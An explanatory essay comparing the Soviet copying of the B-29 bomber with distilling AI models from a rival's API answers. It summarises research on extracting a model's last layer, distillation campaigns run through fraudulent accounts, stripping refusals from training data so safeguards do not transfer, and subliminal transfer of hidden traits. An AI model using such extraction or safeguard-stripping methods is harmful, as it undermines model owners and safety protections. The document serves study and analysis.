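# How distilling an AI model differs from reverse engineering a physical product

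## What does a reverse engineer do with a machine, and a distiller with a model?

Reverse engineering means taking apart or testing a finished product to find out how its maker built it, often to copy it. Engineers have done this with aircraft, computers and chips. Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Many companies distil their own models, but newspapers took up the word because of a different use, in which a developer collects written answers from a stronger rival's service and trains its own model on them.

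People often compare distilling an AI model to reverse engineering a physical product. In both, someone without the maker's plans uses the maker's product to make something that does much the same job. How far the comparison holds depends on what the copier does. The steps are well documented for a Soviet bomber that first flew in 1947 and for six small language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

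### The Tu-4 bomber

Near the end of the Second World War the Soviet Union had perhaps 32 serviceable four-engine bombers, all outdated. The United States had the Boeing B-29 Superfortress, with pressurised cabins and remote-controlled guns. It turned down Soviet requests for some of the aircraft. Walter Boyne, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), puts the cost of the B-29 programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. On 29 July 1944 a B-29 returning from a raid on Manchuria made an emergency landing at Vladivostok. Two more landed there within months and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union, still at peace with Japan, interned the crews and kept the aircraft.

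The museum curator Von Hardesty gives the fullest account of what followed, in Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. In June 1945 Stalin cancelled a bomber that the designer Andrei Tupolev was developing and ordered him to copy the B-29 instead. Tupolev chose one of the three intact aircraft to dismantle, kept another on the ground as a reference and left the third flying.

Tupolev's teams took the chosen aircraft apart in a Moscow hangar, in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They numbered, measured, weighed and photographed each piece and analysed its materials. American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants gave them particular trouble. A thousand draftsmen then produced about 40,000 detailed drawings for some 105,000 parts. To make the parts, he called on 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other bodies. Most of these counts also appear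 in CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, but CBS was covering the same Smithsonian research, so its report doesn't independently confirm them.

American units of measurement caused a problem that careful measuring could not solve. The B-29's standard aluminium skin was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that thickness. Engineers had to work out how much strength each part needed and then choose a slightly thicker or thinner Soviet sheet, between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. Thicker sheet adds weight, which reduces a bomber's range, yet by Hardesty's account the Tu-4 was only one per cent heavier than the B-29. Boyne makes nearly the same claim, that it stayed within one per cent of its design weight. The two agree about the sheet metal but disagree about the drawings. Hardesty writes that Tupolev decided early on not to convert the American units because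 it would take too long, while Boyne writes that each drawing included the conversion. Practice may have varied from part to part.

Stalin wanted an exact copy because changing one part would force changes to its neighbours. Tupolev departed from the order where Soviet industry already made something suitable. He replaced the B-29's Wright engine with a Soviet one, the Shvetsov ASh-73TK, which came out of years of building Wright designs under licence. He also replaced the machine guns with 23-millimetre cannon. The remote-controlled gunnery system had no Soviet equivalent, and his engineers surprised Western observers by managing to reproduce it. Soviet industry could not make tyres of the right size, so agents bought them on the war-surplus market in the West. Yet the team copied even a repair patch on the fuselage and the colour of the interior paint. Leonid Kerber, who worked on the project,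 later explained that copying such details protected everyone from a charge of disobeying Stalin.

The first Tu-4 left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, 23 months after the order. The public saw it that August at an air show near Moscow. The early aircraft had overheating engines, as the B-29 had, along with runaway propellers and landing gear that failed to extend. Soviet factories built roughly 850 Tu-4s.

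Tupolev could learn the shape of the B-29 fairly easily once he had one in a hangar. Dismantling and drawing the plane took up part of the two years, but the larger job was getting hundreds of factories to make things they had never made before.

### DeepSeek's six students

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any passage it gives every possible next token a probability. Billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, determine those probabilities, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

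Training adjusts a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes later, it learns to reproduce example answers the developer has chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks itself, without examples to imitate, and the training process rewards success. Every stage uses compute, the processing power needed to train, test and run models.

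Most frontier companies, those with the most capable models at a given time, keep their weights private. They sell access through an API, a paid online connection that lets a customer's program send questions and receive answers. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1.

R1 is a reasoning model. Before its final answer, it writes a reasoning trace, a step-by-step working-out that can run to thousands of tokens. Many companies hide or summarise these traces in their own products. DeepSeek developed R1's reasoning ability largely through reinforcement learning on a very big model, then transferred the ability to six smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this transfer in some detail.

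The team began by choosing prompts, mostly mathematics and programming problems for which it already had a correct answer or a set of tests. The mathematics problems came only from competitions held before 2023, so that newer competitions could be used for a fair evaluation. The teacher model then wrote several answers to each prompt, each with its full reasoning trace.

Next the team kept only the correct answers. A simple program could check many of them, and DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 compared others with a reference solution. The team also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. The team then added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, many of them from V3's training data. The exact total was 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or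 about 4.3 billion tokens. Three quarters of the samples were mathematics or code.

In one published example of the training data, the problem is to find a whole number that makes a certain minimum value whole as well. The reasoning trace starts with a geometric picture, switches to calculus, and reaches a formula, followed by "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". The check leads to the answer, 12, and a short, tidy solution follows. The student model trains on all of this text, including the expression of doubt.

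Guo and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about which model was the teacher. In one appendix they write that R1 generated the 800,000 samples, but in another they trace the reasoning samples to a version of R1 saved partway through its training, and much of the rest to V3. The second, more detailed account is probably accurate, and it means that the finished R1 was trained on the same samples as its students.

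In the last step, the team trained six students, each starting from an existing open-weight model. Four were from the Qwen family and two from Llama, and they ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The team ran supervised fine-tuning for two or three passes through the samples but did not add reinforcement learning, although it expected that doing so would have helped a good deal. The larger students generally scored higher.

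Guo and colleagues describe the objective of supervised fine-tuning in words. In symbols, training looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

$D$ is the collection of samples, each of which pairs a prompt $x$ with the teacher's text $y$, including both trace and answer. The text has $|y|$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The student's current weights are $\theta$, so $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's text up to that point. The two $\sum$ signs add up the logarithms of these probabilities over every token of every sample. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes $\mathcal{L}$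 a penalty that is never negative.

The penalty is about 0.1 if the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives that token a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty on a batch of 64 samples, then moves to the next batch. One pass through DeepSeek's collection takes about 12,600 adjustments.

The formula does not include the teacher's weights. DeepSeek had them but did not need them, and an outsider with the same 800,000 texts could have trained the same six students. No one has to understand what changed in the student, either. Tupolev's engineers had to decide about every panel, whereas a distiller chooses the prompts and decides how to filter the texts, and an automatic procedure finds the new weights.

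### An older meaning of the word

Some researchers object to calling this distillation, because the term originally named a more exact technique. Training a small model to imitate a large one goes back at least to 2006, when it was called model compression. According to the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google introduced "knowledge distillation" as a technical term. A very large model, or a group of models that vote, gives better predictions but costs too much to run for millions of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained a small model to match the large one's full set of probabilities, including those of the wrong answers.

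"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" argues that the probabilities a large model assigns to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. The ratio reflects what the large model has learned about which things resemble each other, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

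Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues first made them bigger. A model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The function $\exp$ raises the number $e$, about 2.718, to the given power. The sum in the denominator runs over every option $j$, so the probabilities add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. If two options' scores differ by 9, the higher-scoring one is about 8,100 times as probable as the other at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 20 it is only about 1.6 times as probable, and the student can learn from the difference. Training then minimises $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the same temperature.

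Distillation worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues also removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training. After they corrected its bias against 3s, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

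Text from an API gives a distiller much less to work with. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, points out that the original technique is impossible through an API because the service does not give customers the information the technique requires. He would rather call what developers do with API text "training on synthetic data", and he considers most of it rather benign, such as using someone else's model to clean up existing data.

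In the formula, the buyer of text has to set $p_i = 1$ for the token that the teacher wrote and $p_i = 0$ for every other token. With the temperature at 1, that turns Hinton's objective into the one for DeepSeek's students. A buyer who collects a lot of text loses less information than this suggests, because over many answers the teacher writes each token about as often as its probabilities dictate. Many samples can therefore substitute for seeing the probabilities once, at least until filtering changes how often each token appears. The buyer has to pay for those extra samples.

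Lambert is right about the technique, but people now commonly use "distillation" in a broader sense, to mean training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek used the word for its own text-based procedure, and the companies that complain about the practice use it too.

### The accusations of 2026

DeepSeek owned R1, but the dispute is over distilling a teacher model that belongs to someone else. In the post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, reported that three Chinese firms had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic conceded in the same post that distillation is a common and legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models.

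On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, issued a memorandum on distillation. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai quotes him as describing distillation by China-based entities as "deliberate, industrial-scale". A larger figure followed in June, when Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters on a letter from Anthropic to two senators. The company attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, made through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

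The NSA, CISA and FBI also issued an advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named the same four firms, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these firms' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation.

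Anthropic's counts come from its own records, and it linked accounts to firms through internet addresses, account metadata and similar traces, in some cases with support from other companies. The counts also measure what the firms collected, which may differ from what they trained on. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of samples used to train its own R1 students, while MiniMax's 13 million are about sixteen times that number of samples. The agencies' advisory places DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Perhaps the list also covers later updates of R1 and V3, but the version of R1 released in January 2025 cannot have learned from either of those teachers.

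In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. It was responding to accusations about Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on 16 July. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. DeepSeek had already addressed a narrower suspicion in *DeepSeek-R1*, saying that its pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not included such material on purpose. That statement does not cover Claude, or fine-tuning, where distilled text is mostly used. How much the collected text contributed to the Chinese firms' progress is a separate question, as is whether collecting it broke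 any law.

### Where the two kinds of copying can differ

Tupolev could handle every part of the B-29 but then had to manufacture each one, while a distiller never sees the model's parts and has nothing to manufacture. This difference weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show whether distilling helps or hinders the copier by comparison. That depends heavily on the copier's absorptive capacity, its ability to understand and use outside knowledge, which rests on what it already knows. It also depends heavily on the lag, the time between the leader reaching some level of ability and the copier reaching it.

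| Point of comparison | Tu-4, from the B-29 | Student model, from a rival's answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier can see | The whole aircraft, inside and out | Text; the weights stay with the maker |
| Cost and time | Over 900 factories and institutes; 23 months to first flight | The price of the answers, plus fine-tuning |
| What the copier must already have | An aircraft industry, including a suitable engine | A pretrained model and compute |
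| What the copier learns | How to make new materials, parts and systems | How the teacher answers, but not how its maker trained it |
| How fast the target moves | One fixed design | A service whose maker keeps replacing the model |
| Whether the maker can stop it | Hardly, once the aircraft is in foreign hands | Perhaps, since the maker runs the service |

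## What can the copier see, and what ends up in the copy?

Someone who takes a machine apart can see all its parts and how they fit together, but much of what the maker knew stays hidden. Suppose a shaft measures 19.98 millimetres. The original drawing may have specified exactly that, or 20 millimetres give or take a twentieth of a millimetre. Measuring one shaft can't reveal this permitted range, called the tolerance. Too wide a guess will make some parts jam or leak, and too narrow a guess will make every part needlessly expensive. Measuring several shafts helps, but Tupolev dismantled only one B-29.

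Heat treatment is hard to recover for a similar reason. Two pieces of steel with the same composition can differ greatly in hardness because one cooled faster. Laboratory tests narrow down how the maker treated the steel, but they rarely give the exact temperatures and times. The machine also doesn't show which designs its maker tried and abandoned, so a copier who changes the design may unknowingly repeat an old failure.

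By contrast, a customer of an API can watch the model work on any question, as often as the budget allows, but sees none of its parts. The company withholds the weights, the training data, the training method and the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights belong to). OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed none of this, not even the model's size.

Outsiders have once or twice recovered a small part of a model's internals through its API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers, typically a few thousand, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are far more scores than internal numbers, so the scores follow a regular pattern. The team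 used that pattern to calculate the layer, apart from an unknown mixing of the internal numbers.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, whose dimensions are public, the last layer has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the total. In the 65-billion version, the share is 0.4%. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

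### Watching a model work

A distiller therefore has only the model's behaviour to work with, which is less of a handicap than one might expect. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, compared several kinds of information about the same teacher. To make the teacher, they fine-tuned a very small Qwen model on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level maths word problems, which raised its test score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this 40.6-point gain to fresh copies of the original model.

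Students trained on the teacher's scores for the few most likely next tokens, which some APIs provide, recovered 12% of the gain. Those trained on the scores for every token in the vocabulary recovered 56%. Students trained on the teacher's written solutions recovered 96%, scoring about 43% on the test.

Surprisingly, the students trained on full scores did much worse than those trained on text, even though, by one common measure, they had closed 99% of the distance between their own probabilities and the teacher's. This is probably because Nie and colleagues collected the scores over the text of the questions, which the teacher only reads, while the written solutions come from the teacher solving the problems. The experiment shows that a close match in how two models read a question is little evidence that both can answer it. It doesn't show that text is better than probabilities in general,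 and a distiller who could see the probabilities all the way through a solution might do at least as well as one who had only the text.

The 96% is also close to a best case, because the teacher and student were the same small model apart from the fine-tuning, and the skill was narrow. Copying everything a frontier model can do into a different, weaker model is much harder.

### Style, ability and reasoning traces

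In 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, several groups trained small open-weight models on its answers and reported that the models came close to matching it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversation, most of which users had posted online.

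In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a bigger model improved the results, but training on more ChatGPT text didn't.

The crowd workers had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question agree on this 83% of the time. The share of LLaMA's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues print one of the imitator's answers to a technical question about machine learning. It has an opening paragraph,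 a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT's answer does, but it is wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's is mostly correct.

In the same study, imitation could improve an ability if the collected text concentrated on that ability. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of a test called Natural Questions, and trained only on those. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on that test rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Training on the broad collection of conversations had lowered it to 15.

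Reasoning traces have made this kind of concentrated imitation far more productive. A polished answer of the 2023 sort leaves out most of the work behind its conclusion, so a student model can learn to produce answers that look right without learning how to reach them. A trace includes that work, so the student has to learn each small step in order to predict the next line. A small model may manage a series of these steps even when it couldn't reach the conclusion in one.

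Besides adding traces, DeepSeek started from better models and trained its R1 students on a collection with about 29 times as many tokens as the largest one that Gudibande and colleagues used. The collection concentrated on mathematics and code, so its focus was closer to that of the 6,000 factual questions than to that of the 150 million tokens of conversation. The success of R1's students therefore contradicts the 2023 study less than it first appears to, although few readers of that study would have guessed how far concentrated imitation could go.

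Companies that hide their models' full traces often supply summaries instead, which are also useful to a student model. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion weights, on summarised traces from three commercial models. For comparison, they also trained it on questions paired only with final answers. They tested it on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set that draws on competition problems, and averaged the scores over three runs.

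| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, the student still solved very few problems when trained on final answers alone, but more than half when trained on traces. The untuned model scored so low that it probably often failed to give answers in the form the test requires, but the students trained on final answers had learned that form and still got only 3.43%.

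Allouah and colleagues describe the MATH results as the same pattern, which seems generous because most of the improvement there came from the questions and final answers. Claude's traces added about five points, and Gemini's added less than one. In the paper's main experiments, the same student trained on full traces from an open-weight teacher, itself one of DeepSeek's six students. The student scored about 57% on GSM8K, roughly two thirds of its teacher's 87%, but only 15% on the harder MATH test, about a quarter of its teacher's 62%.

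Several things could explain the difference. A model with 3 billion weights may be too small for competition mathematics. The team also cut off the open-weight teacher's traces at 1,024 tokens, about a fifth of the average length in DeepSeek's collection, which would hurt most on difficult problems. Harder problems also tend to take more steps, and imitation has a well-known weakness on tasks with many steps.

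### Why imitation gets worse on long tasks

The weakness is familiar from robotics, where researchers often train a machine to copy an expert. A pure imitator trains only on situations the expert reached. Once it makes a mistake the expert wouldn't have made, it is in a situation its training data doesn't cover, so further mistakes become more likely. Similarly, a student driver who has only watched a perfect driver has never seen how to steer back from the edge of the road.

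*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes a short calculation of how bad this can get. Let a task have $T$ steps, and let the imitator go wrong with probability $e$ at each step as long as it is still on the expert's path. Assume the worst about what follows, namely that after one mistake it never recovers and loses every remaining step. The expected number of lost steps is then

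$$L(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(1-e)^{t-1}\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; \min(T,\; eT^2)$$

The factor $e(1-e)^{t-1}$ is the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$, because the $t-1$ steps before it all have to go right. The factor $T-t+1$ is the number of steps from $t$ through $T$. Each of the $T$ terms in the sum is at most $eT$, so the total is at most $eT^2$. The total is also at most $T$, since only $T$ steps can be lost.

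Take an imitator that goes wrong once in a thousand steps, so that $e = 0.001$. On a task of 100 steps the formula gives an expected loss of 4.9 steps. On a task of 200 steps it gives 18.8. The task is twice as long and the loss is nearly four times as large, which is what growth with the square of $T$ means. (The bound $eT^2$ comes to 10 and 40 here. The true values are about half that, because the first mistake comes on average around the middle of the task.)

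Now suppose the learner has practised on its own attempts and can recover from mistakes. It still goes wrong once in a thousand steps, but it loses only the step on which the mistake happens. The expected loss is $eT$, or 0.1 steps on the shorter task and 0.2 on the longer one. At 200 steps, the pure imitator loses about 94 times as much, although the two learners are equally accurate step by step.

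*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, the best-known method for getting this benefit. The learner attempts the task, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner encountered, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Its mistakes then grow in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

That guarantee depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake, as the version in *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) shows. There the extra loss is at most $uTe$ plus a constant, with $e$ now measured in the situations that the learner itself reaches. The factor $u$ measures how much loss a single wrong step can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is about 1 if the expert can correct the mistake at once, but it can be as large as $T$ if one mistake ruins the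 rest of the task, and the bound then grows with $T^2$ again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without some further assumption, no method can avoid this $T^2$ growth in every case, even if the learner can try things out and consult the expert.

However, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that, under certain assumptions, a student trained only on text its teacher wrote can get as good a guarantee as one that practises on its own attempts. If the student sees the teacher's probabilities only for the tokens the teacher wrote, the main assumption is that the student never produces a text that the teacher would have been vastly less likely to produce. This assumption rules out much of what goes wrong in the robotics example, because a learner that is completely lost does things its expert would hardly ever do. Liu and colleagues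 also note that the constants in their assumptions may grow with the length of the task, so their result does not eliminate the problem of length.

How much a language model's mistake matters depends on whether the model can recover from it, and in mathematics it often can. A reasoning model can notice an error a few lines later and go back. R1's traces contain many passages like the "Wait, that seems too simplified" in the published example, so a student trained on them sees recoveries as well as correct steps. But these are recoveries from the teacher's mistakes, and the student will make others. The assumption of no recovery is most realistic for long tasks with effects outside the text, where a model acting for a user may irreversibly delete a file or send a message.

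A copier can reduce the problem by letting the student practise, for example with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. But practice requires things that the purchased text doesn't include, such as suitable tasks, a way to score the attempts and a lot more compute.

### Missing facts and uncertain safeguards

The builders of a machine copied part by part know about any gaps in it, since a missing part is missing from their drawings too, but a student model can have gaps that nobody has looked for. The clearest case is broad factual recall. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations, its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17 to 10.

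They attribute this to the difference between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model learns nearly all its facts during pretraining, from perhaps a thousand times as much text as their collection held, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it has already learned. Imitating a better-informed model can therefore do harm. When ChatGPT answers an obscure question confidently because it has learned the answer, a student model that hasn't learned it copies only the confidence and in effect learns to guess.

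These results come from small models of 2023, and a much larger collection would contain more facts. But the basic difficulty doesn't depend on the student's size. A method for solving equations applies to equations the student has never seen, whereas knowing one footballer's birthplace doesn't help with another's. A distiller can therefore transfer a method with a limited number of examples, but has to collect facts roughly one at a time or rely on the student's own pretraining.

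Whether safeguards pass to the student is harder to predict. Frontier companies train their models to refuse certain requests and avoid abusive language, and students pick up some of this behavior. Gudibande and colleagues gave their imitators a standard set of prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. The more ChatGPT text an imitator had trained on, the less toxic its output was, because it had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. They counted this as an advantage of imitation, since the copier doesn't have to write safety examples.

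But those imitators trained on ordinary conversations, some of which presumably contained refusals. A collection of solved mathematics and programming problems contains hardly any, and a distiller who wants a more compliant model can delete those few. The student is then likely to learn the teacher's skills without learning to refuse dangerous requests, unless its developer adds safety training separately. How a student handles such requests therefore depends on what data its developer collected and what the developer did afterwards, so it can't be predicted from the teacher's safety alone.

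### Traits that nobody can see in the data

Tupolev's team copied a repair patch that had nothing to do with how the B-29 flew, but anyone could see the patch. Distillation can transfer irrelevant traits that no one can find in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated one of the main experiments.

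In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked the student for its favourite animal. They trained a control student on number lists from a model that had not been given the instruction. For many animals, though not all, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than the control did.

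The effect was larger with politicians. When the teacher's instruction concerned Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing, so reading the data would not have given any warning. Training on the numbers also had the side effect of making Qwen less likely to decline to name a favourite politician, which it normally did 20–25% of the time.

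According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), Cloud and colleagues saw no effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. They explain that two copies of one model start with identical weights, so any adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. As a result, the student picks up the teacher's preference.

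*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the student's preference to a steering vector it had learned. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its output in some direction, such as towards talking about owls. In those experiments, removing the vector from the student suppressed the preference, and adding it to an untrained model produced the preference without any fine-tuning.

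There is some dispute over how robust these results are. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. In their tests, the effect appeared with some sizes of add-on but not others, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, but in only 13% without that instruction, not far above the 9% before training.

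Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree about LoRA in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, because they got the effect in a small model while training all its weights. They also found that the teacher and student don't strictly need to share a base model. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students beat every control student, and the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other came from a different family, OLMo, 14% did and the typical increase was 2.5 points, a far weaker effect but still more than chance would produce.

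These models were tiny by current standards, and a fondness for bears is harmless. But the difference between the two cases matters for the dispute over rivals' answers. A company that distils its own models often starts the student from the same base as the teacher, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base. A company that trains on a rival's API can't do this as long as the rival keeps its weights private, so its model is more likely to pick up the rival model's visible habits than its hidden traits.

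## How much cheaper and faster is distillation than earlier copying?

Copying cost less than inventing long before AI, though often by less than people assume. The economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, made the first systematic measurements and published them in 1981. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, summarised the results. The team asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about the cost and time of legally imitating each of 48 new products. The cost covered everything from applied research and prototypes to factory equipment and the start of marketing, including inventing around any patent. The team measured time from the start of the imitator's research until its product went on sale.

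On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. The ratio varied widely between products, partly with the share of the original cost spent on research, presumably because a copier can skip much of the research but still has to build its own factory. Patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of 33 products, but at least doubled it for six. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

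A sample of 48 products is small. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a much broader Yale University survey of 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. Each manager estimated what a competitor would typically spend to duplicate an innovation, as a percentage of the innovator's research and development (R&D) cost. For new products, the table shows how many industries had a median answer in each range.

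| Kind of new product | 50% or less | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100%, or impossible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Typical, patented | 20 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Major, unpatented | 18 | 58 | 40 | 11 |
| Major, patented | 5 | 17 | 63 | 42 |

These are informed opinions rather than financial records, but they fit Mansfield's average fairly well. They also show that the cost of copying depends heavily on the product. Copying an ordinary unpatented product usually cost about half as much as the original R&D, or less, while in 30 industries managers thought that copying a major patented product would cost more than inventing it had. Guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery were expensive to duplicate even where patents gave little protection, which Levin and colleagues attributed to their complexity.

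The managers' time estimates follow the same order. In about half the industries, they estimated that a competitor would need six to twelve months to copy a typical unpatented product. The usual estimate was one to three years for major products and for typical patented ones. Tupolev's 23 months to a first flight falls within that range for American industry.

Some earlier copying was much cheaper than these averages. Generic drug makers, for instance, reproduced medicines for a small fraction of the original cost, so low cost alone doesn't set distillation apart.

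### The price of 16 million answers

None of the companies accused of distilling Claude has published what it paid, but anyone can estimate the bill from the number of tokens and the list prices. Nathan Lambert estimates in Interconnects that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and counted only MiniMax and Moonshot, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges hardly change the total.

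An API charges one price for input, the tokens a customer sends, and a higher one for output, the tokens the model writes. The bill $B$ is therefore

$$B = N\,\bigl[\,s\,p_{\text{out}} + (1-s)\,p_{\text{in}}\,\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in millions, $s$ is the share of them that is output, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per million tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective 27 May, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models on sale during the campaigns, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, an exchange of 12,500 input tokens and 12,500 output tokens would cost 22.5 cents (3.75 cents for input and 18.75 cents for output), and 16 million such exchanges would cost $3.6 million.

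The next table repeats this calculation for other models and splits. In each cell, the lower figure is for 150 billion tokens and the higher is for 400 billion. The last row shows what the same number of tokens would cost from a newer, more capable model, at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model (input and output price per million tokens) | 10% output | 50% output | All output |
|---|---|---|---|
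| Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($3 and $15) | $0.6–1.7 million | $1.4–3.6 million | $2.3–6.0 million |
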